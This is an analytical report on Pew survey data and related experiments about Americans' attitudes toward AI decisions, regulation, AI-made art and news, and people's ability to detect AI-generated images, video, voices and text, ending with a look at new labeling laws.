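| AI will decide on the loan | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| AI recommended the treatment | 45% | 13% | 41% |

In Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs* (2025), the treatment drew the most positive reaction of the seven situations. People were also less negative about it than about the loan, even though health usually matters more than credit. This fits the idea that people object more when AI decides than when it advises, since the AI only advised the patient's doctor. But the situations also differed in when people learned about the AI. The patient found out only afterward, so some of the 45% who reacted negatively may have disliked the doctor's silence more than the AI's advice. The loan applicant found out before the decision and could still have gone elsewhere.

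Doubts about AI's competence probably don't explain all of the resistance. In 2024, McClain and colleagues asked whether AI would do better or worse than people whose job is to decide who gets a loan. Among the public, 39% said worse, 19% said better and 20% said about the same. If competence were the only concern, the share who disliked the idea of AI deciding on their loan should have been closer to 39% than to the actual 57%. People might also want someone who can listen to their circumstances or answer for a mistake. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two questions come from different surveys and some of the 23% who were unsure in 2024 may also have disliked the idea of AI deciding on their loan.

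### Who should control AI?

People can't control most uses of AI on their own, so much depends on governments and companies. In 2024, 58% of adults worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

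When Gottfried and colleagues repeated the confidence questions in February 2026, the figure for the government had risen to 67%, while the figure for companies was still 59%. Very few people had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in either, at 5% for the government and 8% for companies. The parties had moved in opposite directions:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
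|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, which probably explains much of the change in confidence in the government. People seem to have been judging whoever was in office as well as the government's ability to regulate technology. Distrust rose overall because Democrats lost more confidence than Republicans gained. The figure for companies stayed at 59% because Democrats' confidence in them fell about as much as Republicans' rose.

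## Does it matter to Americans whether AI made something, and can they tell?

For some of the 61% of adults who want more control over AI, control may include knowing when they are looking at its work. Pew asked its full sample two questions about "pictures, video and text." One was how important it is to them to be able to tell whether AI or people made these things, and the other was how confident they are that they could. The questions appeared on the same screen in random order. The topline from Pew Research Center gives these answers:

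| | Important to be able to tell | Confident of being able to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely | 46% | 3% |
| Very | 30% | 9% |
| Somewhat | 17% | 35% |
| Not too | 4% | 35% |
| Not at all | 2% | 18% |

Pew found that 76% of Americans thought it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI made something, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could, and 53% had little or no confidence. So at least 64% of adults (76% minus 12%) considered this ability highly important but were not highly confident that they had it.

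Pew measured people's confidence but didn't test their skill, so the 53% could be realistic or too modest about their ability. It also asked about pictures, videos and text together, and someone might trust themselves to spot a fake photograph but not a chatbot's essay. The question didn't specify how people would tell, so someone who would be satisfied with a reliable label could call the ability extremely important without wanting to learn to spot AI material themselves.

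In the 80,000 Hours interview, Yam suggested that people want to detect AI partly because they want control. She said they may dislike feeling duped, or may think they now need to be able to tell. The same respondents answered the questions about control, so Pew could use its data to check whether those who want more control also care most about detecting AI.

### Learning about AI afterward

Pew's seven scenarios give a better idea of when AI's involvement matters to people. One is about a loan and another is about a medical treatment. In the other five, respondents imagine liking or benefiting from something and then learning that AI produced it. Pew asked half the sample about a speech, a painting and a customer service chat, and the other half about a news article and a song.

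| What AI turns out to have produced | More negative | More positive | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local candidate's speech | 71% | 3% | 25% |
| An informative news article | 56% | 7% | 36% |
| A painting | 49% | 3% | 48% |
| A helpful customer service chat | 41% | 6% | 53% |
| A song | 38% | 3% | 58% |

The answers are not strictly comparable because Pew asked about different reactions. For the painting and the song, people said whether they would like the work less. For the article, they said whether they would feel less confident about what they had learned. For the speech, they judged the candidate.

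Still, the order makes some sense, because human authorship seems to matter most when people rely on the author's sincerity or accuracy. Voters expect a speech to express what the candidate believes, and an AI-written speech may not do that. Candidates have long used human speechwriters, though, and Pew did not ask about those, so some of the 71% might object to any speech the candidate didn't write. Readers of a news article can't check most of its facts and have to trust whoever wrote it. Customers have less reason to care who or what helped them if their problem is solved.

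This doesn't explain why people minded an AI painting more than an AI song. The 11-point gap is well beyond the margin of error, which is about 3 points for a difference between the two half-samples. Pew did not ask for reasons, but perhaps people think of a painting as made by hand and are used to music that involves a lot of electronics.

Although 76% of Americans find it highly important to be able to tell whether AI made something, many say that learning AI was used would not change their view of it. Most said this about a song and a customer service chat, and 48% said it about a painting. The question about telling the difference did not cover songs, but it did cover pictures, which include paintings, so at least 24% of adults must hold both opinions (76% + 48% − 100%). They may be thinking of faked news footage when they call detection important, or they may want to know what they are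 looking at even if they would enjoy it just as much. The 76% therefore doesn't measure how many people would turn away from AI-made work.

### Who minds most

Young adults are much more likely than older people to object to AI art. Pew Research Center reports that 66% of adults under 30 would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those 65 and older. For the song, the figures are 53% and 26%. Young adults are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on creative thinking, which fits these answers, and some may hope to earn a living from creative work.

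Reactions to the painting also varied by race and ethnicity. 54% of White adults would like it less, compared with 49% of Asian, 40% of Hispanic and 34% of Black adults. The pattern was similar for the news article, which 62% of White adults reacted to negatively, compared with 51% of Asian, 44% of Hispanic and 42% of Black adults. Age can't explain the difference over the painting, because White Americans are older on average and older people minded it less. White adults were also the least worried about missing out on AI's benefits, so they may see less to gain from AI.

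### What people predict and what they do

A hypothetical question shows which reaction people expect to have, or think they ought to have, but not how strong it would be, since "like the painting less" covers both mild disappointment and disgust. People may also find it hard to imagine really liking a painting they have never seen. Experiments avoid some of these problems by showing people the same work with different information about who made it.

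Experimental results mostly agree with what Pew's respondents predicted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, describes an experiment in which 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when researchers presented them as AI-generated. In another experiment, readers preferred news articles they believed a person had written to identical ones credited to a computer. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment closer to Pew's scenario, in which participants rated an image without knowing its maker, then lowered their ratings after learning that it came from AI.

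These experiments support the direction of Pew's results but not the exact percentages, because an average rating can fall whether half the participants like a painting a little less or a few like it much less. The effect of an AI label also depends on the setting. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with Airbnb profiles that people had written. Telling participants that AI had written a profile reduced their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. The title of another study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (2025), suggests that a label's effect can also be narrow.

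People who dislike AI art often like it when they don't know AI made it. Chen and colleagues analyzed a public test from 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures, and then chose a favorite. Of those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose a picture made by AI, and 80% of those who did so believed a person had made it. Pew asked its respondents to imagine being in this position and then finding out that AI had made the picture. The test did not record how participants felt after they found out. It also ran on a blog, Astral Codex Ten, whose readers are not typical Americans, and its organizer had left out AI pictures with obvious defects.

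### How well can people tell?

Five recent experiments tested the skill Pew asked about. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) and *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used still images. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) and *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used silent video clips. In all five, participants judged a mix of real and AI-made items one at a time.

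| Experiment | Participants | Material | AI models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 165 | Images chosen to be difficult | Midjourney | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | 85% |
| Tan and colleagues | 136 | Photos of damaged goods, receipts and similar evidence | Six, including Gemini-3-Pro-Image and GPT-Image-1.5 | 65% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Film, historical and nature clips | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | 60% |
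| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Everyday scenes | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 62% |

If half the clips are real, guessing gives a score of about 50%. Someone who recognized a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would score about 62% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.62).

The 85% for portraits is the exception. Participants had four practice rounds with feedback, and many said they looked for a painting-like appearance, which was a useful clue with these models. Two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-made, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Even so, the result shows that people can often recognize images from some models.

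How well people spot AI images and video depends heavily on the model. Tan and colleagues found that participants caught 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 52% of those from GPT-Image-1.5 and 48% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which is no better than chance. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people recognized 79% of the clips LTX Video animated from a still image, but 43% of those Veo 3 produced from a written description. Newer models have come out since these tests, so people may well do worse with the best AI images and video today.

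People also mistake real things for AI. Tan and colleagues' participants wrongly rejected 36% of the genuine photos and 51% of the genuine receipts. Someone who responds to AI by doubting everything would miss fewer fakes but reject even more real evidence.

The evidence on voices and text is thinner. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which listeners identified whether a voice was AI-generated with about 60% accuracy. They mistook cloned voices for the real speaker about 80% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants classified only 37.5% of scam-call recordings correctly, but the study had just 22 participants. For text, Chen and colleagues cite research in which readers judged AI poems to be human-written more often than poems by famous poets. The poems in the data they reanalyzed came from ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, and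 are a poor guide to what current models can write.

### Is the low confidence justified?

Americans as a group seem to judge their ability to spot AI realistically. Xue and colleagues tested US adults in November 2025, five months after Pew's survey, and first asked them how many clips they would get right. On average they expected 62%, almost exactly their actual average. The sample roughly matched the population on age, gender and race, but it came from an online platform for paid research, so its members may be more used to the internet than most people.

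Individual errors were often larger than the average suggests, however. The least accurate quarter of participants expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. So some of the 53% in Pew's survey who doubt their ability to detect AI are probably quite good at it, and some of the 12% who feel sure are probably not. People who used AI more and said they knew more about it did better, but they also overrated themselves more. Older participants did worse, but their expectations were not proportionately lower.

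Kim and Kim found that people who were more confident of detecting AI tended to be more accurate. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, participants were right 82% of the time when they were completely certain of an answer, and much less often when they were unsure. People's certainty about a particular image may be a better guide to their accuracy than a general belief that they are good at spotting AI.

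### What labels can do

Laws now require labels on some AI-made content. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reports that from August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act obliges companies that make or use AI to label content that looks authentic but isn't. A news digest, BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, gives December 2 as the start of the duty to mark AI output, so some obligations may have begun later. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, set August 2, 2026, as the date from which large AI providers must embed hidden markers in AI images, video and audio, but not text, and offer the public a free detection tool. People who can't tell by looking can use a label or detectable marker to learn that AI made something, provided that the maker complied and nobody removed it. But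 a missing label doesn't prove that a person made something, and people tend to forget this. When only some items carry a warning, viewers find the unlabeled ones more credible, even after researchers explain how the labeling works.
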